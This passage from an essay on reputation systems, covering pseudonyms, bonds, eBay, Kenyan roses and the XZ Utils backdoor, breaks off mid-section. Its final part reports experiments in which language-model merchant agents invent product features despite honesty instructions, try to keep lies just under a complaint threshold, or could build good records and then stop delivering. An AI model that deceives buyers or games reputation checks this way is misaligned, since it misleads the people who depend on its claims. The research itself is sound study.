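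The first stage must still be large enough to be informative. In *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and divide fixed total stakes between the two rounds. If the first round is worth almost nothing, anyone can cooperate in it at little risk, so cooperation reveals little. If too much is left for the second round, the temptation to defect there is too strong. An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson found that pairs earned the most when the first round carried about a third of the stakes.

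### Why honest newcomers must pay for cheats

The defences so far depend on the seller keeping the same name. AER gives a cheat more reason to change its name, because a seller that has defected eight times needs 1,214 deliveries to repair its score, while a new account reaches 0.8 after 16.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain why free name changes force a community to treat newcomers badly. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name. Some players leave each round and new ones replace them, but existing players can take a new name for free.

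If newcomers are trusted, a player can defect in every round and return under a new name each time. One way to stop this is for everybody to defect forever once anyone has defected. This works if nobody makes a mistake, but in a large population somebody soon defects by accident and cooperation collapses.

The alternative is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who defect against them at least some of the time. A player who defects and returns under a new name must then go through this again. If 10% of players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

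Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do much better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. The proof has two main steps:

1. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers that defecting and starting again doesn't pay.
2. The least wasteful way to create this difference is to let established players take from newcomers, because part of what newcomers lose then goes to someone else.

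In the running example, a market could make every new account wait before it can trade. A seller that cheats gains 75, and waiting w periods before it can sell again costs it 225 × (1 − 0.9^w). A three-period wait costs it 61, which is too little to deter cheating, but a four-period wait costs it 77, which is enough. An honest newcomer must also wait, and four periods cut the value of its business from 250 to 164. Protecting an order for 200 would take a wait of 11 periods, and no finite wait can protect an order for 300.

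Waiting is wasteful because buyers also lose the trade. A discount would be better because the first customer benefits from the low price. If a newcomer must sell its first good for 16.67 instead of 100, starting again costs it 83.33. Discounted back one period to the time of the theft, that loss is worth 75, which just cancels the gain from the theft. Friedman and Resnick note that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices.

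Friedman and Resnick compare their result with models by Ghosh and Ray, Kranton, and Watson, in which partners can leave each other at any time. A player who leaves gets a random new partner who knows nothing about the player's past. If a new partner were as good as an old one, players would gain by betraying each partner and moving on. Every relationship therefore has to begin on worse terms, such as a period of small stakes, even when both partners are honest. In Friedman and Resnick's own model, an established player whose partner misbehaves keeps a good reputation and doesn't have to start over.

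Nojoumian proposes another way to favour established sellers, by including a seller's time in the market in the trust function. A seller that changes its name loses this advantage. But the function also lowers a long-established seller's score less when it defects, which weakens the penalty for the sellers buyers trust most. A seller that plans to leave the market also loses nothing when its time resets to zero.

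### Entry fees and limits on accounts

A fee for each new name has the same effect as a waiting period but doesn't delay trade. In the running example, the fee must be at least 83.33, which keeps out honest sellers that don't plan to stay long. A seller that expects to trade for three periods would earn only 68 before the fee, so it wouldn't join.

Friedman and Resnick point out that no single entry fee suits everyone. In their example, some players are rich and care about money a hundred times less than others. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating and rejoining is more than the poor could gain from taking part. Returning the fees to members would compensate those who stay, but some might stay just to collect the payments.

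Fees have an advantage over waiting periods when one seller can run several accounts. A cheat could open a new account every period and, after the first four periods, always have another one ready. The wait would then no longer deter it, but it would still have to pay a fee for every account.

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) describes other ways to limit attackers who create many accounts. A central authority can issue identities and require a payment or computing work for each one, but the system then depends on that authority. Without a central authority, a system could tie each identity to an internet address, but attackers can fake addresses. Another method maps which users trust each other. An attacker's accounts will have few links to honest users, however many there are, so the system can limit the group's influence.

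Valapu and colleagues use shared liability. If a defective chip passes through several sellers in an untrusted network, all of them lose the same percentage of their scores, because one company may be selling under several names. The buyer who brings the chip into a trusted network also loses that percentage. This gives buyers a reason to check their suppliers, but it also lowers the scores of careful distributors for defects they didn't cause.

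Friedman and Resnick's own solution is to give each person one permanent pseudonym for each community. Members can trust a newcomer who uses one, because a cheat can't get a second. An intermediary checks that nobody receives two, and a cryptographic method called a blind signature stops it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare this to an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name.
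2. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the applicant can then show to others.

An intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym by noting when it first appears, so applicants should wait a random time before using it. In the model, this scheme restores almost full cooperation without a charge for newcomers. But somebody must first verify that each applicant is a different person.

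### Bonds and the last sale

A bond is money or another stake that the seller forfeits if it is shown to have defected. Suppose our seller, with a future rent of 225, receives an order worth 1,000, ten times the usual size. It would save 750 by not shipping but lose the 225 in future rent, so the bond must be at least 525 to deter it. For an order k times the usual size, the minimum bond is 75k − 225.

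Bonds work even on a seller's last sale, because the penalty doesn't depend on later business. With no future rent, the seller needs a bond of 75 for an ordinary order and 750 for the large one. If buyers know the seller has posted such a bond, they can pay in advance for the last order, and the expectation of cheating on that order no longer stops trade on earlier ones.

These figures assume the holder returns the bond as soon as the seller delivers. If the holder keeps it for one period, our seller values the returned money at only 90% of its amount, so the bond on the large order must be 583 instead of 525. The delay costs an honest seller 58 of the 250 it earns on that order. Even a reliable seller can't take the order if it doesn't have 583 to post.

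Someone must also establish whether the seller defected. If the holder can prove only half of all thefts, the bond on a last sale must be twice as large. If the holder can't tell theft from accident, honest sellers forfeit their bonds when parcels get lost. If 5% of parcels get lost, the bond on a last ordinary sale must be 79, because shipping no longer guarantees that the seller gets it back. An honest seller then forfeits about 4 per sale on average, out of a profit of 25.

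Whoever holds the bonds must also be trustworthy, since a holder with bonds of 525 from each of a thousand sellers could gain 525,000 by disappearing. Kerr's warning about deposits also applies, because whoever receives forfeited bonds gains from false complaints. Giving forfeited bonds to charity avoids this, but then a cheated buyer gets no compensation. Friedman and Resnick see the need for a trusted authority as the main disadvantage of bonds compared with entry fees, which don't require anyone to judge a seller's conduct.

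In escrow, a related method, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the good arrives. A seller that doesn't ship gets nothing, so even an unknown seller has a reason to deliver. Friedman and Resnick note that escrow services add significant transaction costs. The seller must also pay for the good before receiving any money.

A good name can serve as a bond if its owner can sell it. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately keeps its owner honest until the end. In the running example, a newcomer would pay up to 86 for an established name to avoid the four-period wait. If a retiring seller can sell its name for that price next period, the sale is worth 77 today, slightly more than the 75 the seller would gain by stealing its last ordinary order. However, the buyer may be a cheat, who could recover the price by stealing a single order for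 300.

### Should buyers forgive a failure?

The case for strict rules is that cheats exploit forgiveness, as in the con-man attack. Salehi-Abari and White's AER still allows forgiveness, but makes it slower after each defection.

A short penalty may be enough to sustain cooperation, and a long one does more damage when the failure was an accident, which favours forgiving rules. Friedman and Resnick show this for players who can't change their names. If everyone defects against a player for one round after that player misbehaves, cooperation survives occasional mistakes, and the average payoff is at least 0.98 when 1% of moves are mistakes. If everyone defects forever after any defection, the average payoff falls to zero.

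Suspending a seller for one period isn't enough in the running example, because a theft gains the seller 75 and a missed sale costs it only 25. Suppose 5% of sales end in an accident that earns the seller nothing, and buyers can't tell accidents from thefts. Buyers could exclude a seller permanently after its first failure or suspend it for a fixed time. At δ = 0.9, the shortest suspension that keeps the seller honest is six periods. Four would be enough without accidents, but accidents make good standing less valuable, so a seller that steals has less to lose.

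| Penalty for any failure | Value of an honest seller's business at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ at which sellers stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 164 | 0.79 |
| Six-period suspension | 196 | 0.87 |

Suspension is better for everyone if sellers are patient. Buyers keep access to a good supplier about 77% of the time, whereas under permanent exclusion they lose it after an average of 20 sales. But a less patient seller, with δ = 0.8, would deliver under the threat of permanent exclusion and steal under the threat of suspension. The better rule therefore depends on the sellers' patience, which buyers may not know. Suspension also works only if the seller can't trade under another name in the meantime.

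Buyers could instead tolerate a failure rate of, say, one order in twenty. This protects honest sellers who lose 5% of their parcels, but it also lets a seller that loses none steal every twentieth order, as a minimum score of 95% does. A lower limit would allow fewer thefts but exclude some honest sellers. Buyers can avoid this trade-off only if they have evidence of what caused each failure, such as a courier's tracking record.

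False complaints make strict rules riskier. Hoffman and colleagues explain that a system that reacts strongly to negative feedback punishes a cheat quickly but also lets a group of liars ruin an honest seller. A weaker reaction limits the harm from liars but lets a cheat go on for longer. Requiring proof of a transaction with every complaint helps, although a competitor can still buy something cheap just to complain about it.

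## What do human markets and experiments show?

In real markets, reliable sellers tend to have loyal customers, but it is hard to tell whether having loyal customers made the sellers reliable or their reliability attracted the customers. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide which buyers and sellers can find each other again.

### Repeat business in a laboratory market

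Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, had students in Zurich trade in a market with seven buyers and ten sellers for 15 periods. Each period, a buyer offered a price from 1 to 100 and requested a quality. Buyers could make the offer to everyone or privately to one seller, whom they identified by number. The seller who accepted then chose the actual quality, from 1 to 10, and could ignore the buyer's request. A buyer earned ten times the quality minus the price. A seller earned the price minus a cost that rose with quality, or 5 without a contract.

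Everyone knew when the market would close, so if all sellers had cared only about money, and everyone had known this, quality should have been 1 throughout. It averaged 6.9. Most trades began with a private offer, buyers punished poor quality by ending the relationship, and partners shared the gains about equally.

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, reversed the ratio of buyers to sellers, using ten buyers and seven sellers, so a seller who lost a customer could easily find another. In some sessions everyone kept the same ID, and in others the IDs changed at random every period, so nobody could return to a former partner. Average quality was 6.7 with fixed IDs and 4.9 with random ones. In a third version, sellers had to deliver the agreed quality, and more than 85% of trades were one-off. People mostly formed relationships when they needed them to secure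 good quality.

The prospect of repeat business therefore raised quality by about 1.8 points. The sessions with random numbers took place 18 months after the others, but all participants were students at the same two universities, and a difference in quality this large would rarely arise by chance.

Yet even sellers whom nobody could recognise delivered quality far above the minimum of 1. Brown and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, since some people repay a good price with good quality even if they will never meet the buyer again. A designer who assumed that all sellers were opportunists would overestimate how much of their good behaviour comes from the promise of future business.

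The table compares the two markets when identification numbers were fixed. The buyers' profits follow from the average qualities and prices.

| | 7 buyers, 10 sellers | 10 buyers, 7 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Average price | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Buyer's average profit per trade | 28.9 | 12.8 |
| Trades in relationships of two or more periods | 62% | 47% |
| Trades in relationships of six or more periods | 45% | 23% |
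| Offers from current partners that sellers accepted | 98% | 72% |

In both markets, buyers offered another contract to 80% of the sellers who had delivered the quality they asked for. When sellers were scarce, more of them turned the offer down, usually for one that paid at least as much. Good standing was also worth less then, because buyers offered their current sellers 14.6 more than the average public offer, compared with 23.5 when sellers were plentiful.

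Quality still held up, and Brown and colleagues suggest this was because higher prices drew more reciprocal effort from sellers, which made up for the weaker threat of losing a customer. If so, competition for reliable sellers doesn't have to lower quality, but buyers pay higher prices to maintain it. The evidence on how long relationships lasted is less certain, because there were only five sessions of each kind and the difference in the share of one-off trades could easily be chance.

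Quality rose slightly until period 11 and then fell sharply, as one would expect when everyone knows the end date. In the last five periods, sellers delivered less for the same offer. The decline began earlier and was larger when sellers were scarce.

### What changes when people can choose or drop their partners

In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, Barclay and Willer (2007) found that people were more generous when an observer would use their behaviour to choose a partner than when the observer would only learn about it. Observers tended to choose the more generous candidate, so generous people benefited. Generosity in such a setting is weaker evidence of how a person behaves when nobody is choosing.

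Other experiments let people cut ties to partners they disliked. Players were linked in a network, and each usually chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini) compares several of these studies. In one by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), cooperation stayed at around 60% when players could often change their connections. With the payoffs that Antonioni and colleagues used, cooperation decays if the network is fixed.

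The freedom to leave helps little if people know nothing about each other. Cuesta and colleagues varied how many of a player's last moves others could see. Cooperation fell from about 50% to 20% when they saw none, but stayed between 50% and 60% when they saw three or five. Gallo and Yan found that cooperation was about 30% when players saw only their direct neighbours' records, and 50% to 60% when they saw everyone's. Seeing everyone's record let players judge a new partner before forming a tie.

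People may also decline to pay for this information. In an earlier experiment by Antonioni and other researchers, cooperation reached 80% to 90% when players could look up a potential partner's last action for free, but ended between 40% and 60% when they had to pay. The experiments used different payoffs and rules, so only comparisons within each experiment show the effect of information.

### Paying to fake a record

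Trust models rely on records that people may be able to falsify. Antonioni and colleagues tested what happens when everyone knows this. They divided 140 students in Lausanne into seven groups of twenty. Each student began with four neighbours and played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing how many there would be. Two players earned 7 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing.

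A player's score was the number of times they had cooperated in the last five rounds. Other players used it to decide whom to cut off and whom to accept as a new neighbour. They couldn't see the order of the five actions or recognise a former partner.

In three groups, the scores were always genuine. In the other four, players could raise their displayed score for one round by paying 4 points per unit. For example, a player who had cooperated twice could pay 8 points to display a score of 4. With four cooperating neighbours, defecting earned 40 points instead of 28, and the extra 12 points were enough to raise the displayed score by three.

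The fake scores had no clear effect on how much people cooperated. In both versions, about 60% of players cooperated at the start and about half at the end. About 60% of players rarely or never bought a better score. The others, whom Antonioni and colleagues call cheaters, cooperated less and bought more than half a unit per round on average. They typically displayed a score of about 3, which was high enough to keep their neighbours and cheaper than a perfect record.

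After paying for their fake scores, the cheaters earned more than the honest players. They earned about as much as the average player in the groups with genuine scores, so the honest players took most of the loss. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.37 with fake scores and 0.27 without them.

The title's claim that cheating pays calls for caution, because the researchers randomly assigned people to genuine or falsifiable scores but let the players decide whether to cheat. The cheaters also defected more often, so we can't infer from their higher earnings what an honest player would have gained by buying a better score. Seven groups are also too few to conclude that fake records leave cooperation unharmed. The price mattered too, since very few people bought anything in a trial session at 9 points per unit.

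### Which customers got the roses?

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) studied a real market with much higher stakes, where courts were of little use. Kenyan growers export roses either through auctions in the Netherlands or directly to foreign wholesalers. If a wholesaler refuses to pay and claims that the flowers arrived in poor condition, nobody can easily prove otherwise. Of 74 growers surveyed, 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any provision on volume, quality or delivery dates.

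Macchiavello and Morjaria used four years of customs records, which covered every shipment, to follow 189 established relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. Before the events they study, the average pair had completed about 310 shipments over nearly two and a half years.

The auction price gives an estimate of how much the future of the relationship was worth to the two sides. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 70 for roses that would fetch 100 at auction in the week of Valentine's Day. The exporter could gain 30 by selling them at auction instead, and the buyer could save 70 by accepting the roses and not paying. If neither cheats, the future of the relationship must be worth at least 30 to the exporter and 70 to the buyer, or 100 in total, which is the auction value of the week's shipment.

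For each relationship, the researchers picked the week in which this value was highest. On average, it was 384% of the relationship's normal weekly revenue, so the partners together had almost four weeks' revenue to lose, and possibly more. The exporter alone had at least about 1.6 weeks' revenue to lose. These figures assume that cheating would end the relationship within a week and that the auctions would take the same roses.

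The temptation to cheat also seemed to limit how much people traded. If a relationship is only just valuable enough to prevent cheating, a 10% rise in the auction price should reduce the shipment by about 10%, which keeps its auction value the same. The estimated reduction was 9.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%.

Partners entrusted each other with more over time. When the number of past shipments in a relationship doubled, its estimated value rose by about half. This comparison follows the same pairs over several seasons, so the increase isn't merely due to weaker relationships ending sooner. It is consistent with buyers starting small and ordering more as they become convinced that an exporter is reliable, though partners might also get better at working together.

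In January 2008, violence broke out in parts of Kenya after a disputed election. None of the surveyed growers had expected the violence. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, compared with 1% elsewhere. These growers could no longer supply every customer and had to choose whom to supply first.

Growers in these regions cut their auction sales by about half but their shipments to direct buyers by only about 16%. Most direct buyers were paying less than the auction price at the time, so growers gave up immediate income to protect these relationships. The pattern also held when Macchiavello and Morjaria compared auction and direct sales by the same grower.

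Some growers set up camps for threatened workers, hired guards, or shared transport. In the affected regions, growers that sold only at auction lost a larger share of their workers than growers that sold only to direct buyers. The gap was 40 percentage points after adjusting for differences between farms and their workforces, although the estimate comes from 42 growers.

Growers protected some direct buyers more than others. Deliveries held up better the more past shipments a relationship had, up to about 500, and then less well as the number rose further. The estimates imply that a customer with 900 past shipments fared about as well as one with 100. About a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions were past the peak. The regions without violence showed no such pattern.

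Macchiavello and Morjaria explain both halves of the curve by how a missed delivery would affect the buyer's opinion. A new relationship isn't yet worth much effort to save. In a somewhat older relationship, the exporter has a lot to lose and the buyer still has doubts. After hundreds of deliveries, the buyer is already convinced, and one failure during a crisis changes little. Exporters appear to have taken advantage of this, though under great pressure rather than out of greed. A Beta score likewise changes little after one failure if it is based on hundreds of successes.

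The violence was outside the growers' control, so their response to it is good evidence that they put direct customers ahead of the auctions. The effect of a relationship's age is less certain, because nobody assigned old and new customers at random. Old customers may have been more understanding for reasons unrelated to the exporter's record. Macchiavello and Morjaria did rule out the explanation that buyers simply paid more to get their roses, since prices in these relationships barely changed during the violence.

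In the regions affected by the crisis, 17% of relationships between exporters and buyers didn't survive into the next season, about twice the share elsewhere. Relationships there were more likely to last if the exporter had delivered more during the crisis. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, buyers who have found a grower they trust don't want to search for new, untested ones.

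### What is a good record worth on eBay?

Unlike a wholesaler who remembers an exporter, most buyers on eBay have only the seller's published record. Sellers with good records may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster, so higher prices don't prove that buyers are paying for the record. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and two colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that controlled for these differences. An established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards, some under his usual name and others under new names with hardly any record. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for the lots under his usual name.

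Suppose our seller's good reputation likewise adds 8 to a price of 100. At δ = 0.9, the extra income from future sales is worth 72, slightly less than the 75 it could gain from one theft. If it could return at once under a new name and sell just as often, the premium alone wouldn't keep it honest. In the experiment, one or two negative ratings also didn't lower the price buyers would pay a new seller. But the experiment involved a single dealer and inexpensive goods, so the premium could be quite different for laptops.

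Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%, and further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first had. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

Build-then-defect would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit it too. A seller who has decided to quit may become careless without stealing anything. Bad ratings may also drive away customers and force an honest seller out. Feedback records alone can't distinguish these cases, because they show that buyers were unhappy but not what the seller intended.

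### When trust was the target

The intention is clearer in exit scams on darknet markets, which are hidden websites that sell mostly illegal goods. Buyers can't go to the police, so many of these markets hold payments in escrow. The administrators of a large market called Evolution earned the trust of buyers and sellers by running it for more than a year. Its escrow protected buyers from dishonest sellers but gave the administrators a growing sum to steal. In March 2015, they closed the site and disappeared with the money users had deposited.

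The attack on XZ Utils shows that an agent can build a reputation without selling anything. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression programs included in many Linux systems. Volunteers maintain it, and in late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements. Other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged its overworked maintainer to accept help. Over about two years, Jia Tan gained the right to change the code and publish new versions.

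The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control of certain computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. He published a warning on 29 March, before the affected versions had reached most Linux users.

The contributor's record of useful work was poor evidence of what they would do with the power to release software. As in a value imbalance attack, each improvement was worth little compared with secret access to many computers. Threatening to reject future contributions couldn't have deterred somebody who contributed only to gain that access. The accounts that pressed for a new maintainer seem to have been part of the plan, much like false witnesses for a seller, but nobody has publicly established who was behind them.

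Cases like these prove that patient deception happens, but not how often, because attackers who are never discovered, or who give up before attacking, leave records that look like those of honest contributors.

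## Do AI agents sustain these schemes or exploit them?

AI agents often become more reliable when others can see their records, but the effect varies a lot with the market's rules and the model in use. The effect is also easy to overestimate, because the attackers in these experiments mostly cheat from the start instead of earning trust first.

### Learning agents that choose their partners

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually repeats those that earn higher rewards. Selfish agents that learn to play the prisoner's dilemma this way with random partners usually end up defecting, because defecting earns more in any one game. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) let such agents see how others had recently played and choose their partners. Although the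 agents were still rewarded only for their own results, they learned to cooperate with most partners and retaliate against defectors.

Partner choice matters because it changes how many games an agent gets. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while an agent that defects alone earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. If three agents choose to play with a known cooperator and nobody chooses a known defector, the cooperator earns 6 from those games. The defector plays only the game it starts itself and earns at most 3. A good record brings extra games only once agents have learned to look for cooperators.

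Even a weaker form of partner choice can sustain cooperation. Leung and Turrini (2024) studied learning agents that could leave a partner but not choose the replacement, which was random. The agents learned on their own to leave defectors and stay with cooperators, and cooperation survived.

Agents find it harder to learn from reputation labels. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos and three colleagues had agents learn both what a label meant and which behaviour earned it. Groups often settled on useless conventions, since an agent gains nothing from a good label that everyone ignores. Cooperation became stable when the researchers added some agents with fixed behaviour and gave the others extra reward for strategies that did well when played against themselves.

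Punishment raises the same problem, because agents have to agree on what to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) let learning agents see every punishment in their group, so each could learn what the others disapproved of. This helped the groups settle on shared norms.

### Do language models reward a good record?

A language model is trained on text about reputation and the prisoner's dilemma, so it might avoid these difficulties. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning). They told each model to earn as many points as possible and described the games without naming them.

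The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the other player decides whether to share the returns.

When each game was a one-off, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then repeated the games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In one version, the partners stayed the same. In two others, every model got a new random partner each round and saw the partner's last three rounds. The second of these reputation versions also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done before.

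The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The shares for single games are calculated from the average payoffs.

| Setting | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
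| New partners, with their records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

On average, reputation did about half as well as repeated play. It did best in the trust game, which is the closest of the four games to buying from a seller.

The models had a 0.8 chance of playing another round, which was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 once but loses 1 in every later round if others respond by defecting, so a chance of 0.5 would have been enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and a clean record helps an agent only if others treat it better as a result.

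The models mostly did not sustain these schemes. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with a partner that had no record at all. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Because a good record earned no better treatment than a blank one, a seller who cheated buyers like these would lose nothing by coming back under a new name.

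Timing may explain part of this odd result. Partners lacked records only in the first round. By the time they had records, the models had also seen others defect, so the models may have been reacting to defection in the group rather than to cooperators in particular. Their written reasoning fits this explanation. Under the reputation rules, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others would do, and none contained the usual talk of returning favours.

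The models also did worse when another round was more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, they achieved 0.54 of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 0.32 when it was 90%. However, the researchers gave later rounds more weight when the game was likelier to continue, so a gradual decline in cooperation would make the 90% result lower even if the models ignored the odds.

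The researchers assigned partners at random, so a good record could bring better treatment but not more games, the reward that matters most to a seller. The poor results for reputation therefore suggest that showing models each other's records isn't enough when they can't use those records to choose a different partner. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings on partner choice.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. With fixed partners, the share of the gain rose from 0.59 to 0.99, because the models that sustained cooperation displaced the others. In one-off games, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. This calculation requires fixed match-ups between models, so the researchers couldn't apply it to reputation.

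### Cooperation through gossip

Models did much better with records written in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. Instead, it posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors read these messages before deciding whether to help.

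The table shows how often agents helped in games with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. The last three models varied a lot between runs, so their order means little, but the effect of gossip is too large and consistent to be chance.

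Two features of the design probably helped. The discount factor was 0.99, so future payoffs counted for more than in CoopEval. Each group also ran on a single model, whereas CoopEval mixed six, and copies of one model are likely to interpret a message in the same way.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than they had with the original messages. The reinforcement learners had the same problem with labels. Ordinary language largely solves it because agents can understand "this agent refused to help me" without first agreeing on what it means.

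When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when gossip was possible, as the argument from the last sale predicts, while some chat models went on helping. The reasoning models also helped less when the researchers lowered the discount factor. An agent like this can build a spotless record while many interactions remain, then stop delivering near the end.

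Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the first, one agent always refused to help and posted nothing, and the others helped it less and less as complaints about it spread. In the second, two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and slandered the rest. Most models still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Both attacks start from the first round. An agent that helps others for thirty rounds before it stops would be harder to catch, since truthful gossip about it would be favorable.

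*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren et al., 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents rate each other from experience and hearsay, and can form or cut ties. Cooperative clusters formed, and exploitative agents became isolated. The agents preferred to pass on good news rather than bad, which would give a trusted agent more time to cheat before warnings spread. Zhu and colleagues point out that this line of work includes altruistic agents from the start, so it doesn't show that selfish agents would begin cooperating on their own.

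The option to punish others doesn't help every model. In a similar donor game by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more when they could pay to punish others, but groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents did not.

### Does losing sales make a model more honest?

A merchant agent that writes its own product listings can win customers by inventing features. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a simulated market from real product catalogues and ran it with Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, despite instructions to be honest. When the same models acted as buyers, they strongly preferred these listings to honest ones.

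The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that ignores a normal level of complaints. If D is the merchant's complaint rate and r its reputation from 0 to 1, each round's penalty is

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075),

or zero if D is below 7.5%. The constant c sets the overall strength. A merchant with few complaints gradually regains any reputation it has lost, and a merchant with a lower reputation sells less.

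Because of the middle factor, a fully trusted merchant loses 4.6 times as much reputation as a merchant with no trust for the same complaint rate. This is the opposite of Yu and Singh's rule, under which the most trusted sellers lose the least. The researchers reason that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints. They had to assume how strong this effect is because a platform can't measure it without seeing the lies.

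Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 96% under a Beta score and under a moving average that gives recent complaints more weight, because mistaken complaints count against the seller under both.

Protecting buyers by sending them elsewhere is one thing, and making the merchant itself more honest is another. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues compared merchants in four situations:

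- **No penalty and no note.** Lying cost nothing.
- **No penalty, with a neutral note.** The merchant received a general reminder to reflect.
- **Penalty, with the same neutral note.** Lying now cost reputation and sales.
- **Penalty, with a pointed note.** After its rating fell, the merchant received a note telling it to reconsider whatever it had done that might have lowered its rating and sales.

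Neither the penalty alone nor the neutral note did much to change the share of features that the merchants invented. With the pointed note and a memory that kept the lesson, that share fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the merchants held back only when lying reduced their sales. But in their own trials, a note shown in every round made merchants more honest even where lying didn't reduce sales, so the wording alone can reduce lying. None of the four groups received the pointed note without a penalty, so the models may have become cautious because the note prompted them to reconsider, rather than because they weighed future income.

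Either way, a designer can't assume that a model will connect a fall in sales with its own lies. The theory of future rent depends on the seller noticing what it stands to lose, and some of these merchants needed a program to point that out.

Without the memory, merchants invented features again as soon as their ratings recovered. Their records looked like those of a seller that rebuilds trust in order to steal again, but the loss of the reminder explains the pattern without any such plan.

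The researchers also told merchants to exploit the 7.5% allowance by keeping their lies just under it. The models couldn't judge how much to lie. They invented 47% to 77% of the features they added, and their reputations collapsed. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have done far less damage per round and avoided any penalty. The trials lasted only six rounds, which left little time for a long honest period before an attack.

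### Ratings compared with staked warrants

In TruthMarketTwin, a market simulated by Lei and colleagues, a seller can also back a single claim in a listing with a bond, called a warrant. If the buyer challenges the claim and it is false, the seller loses the bond.

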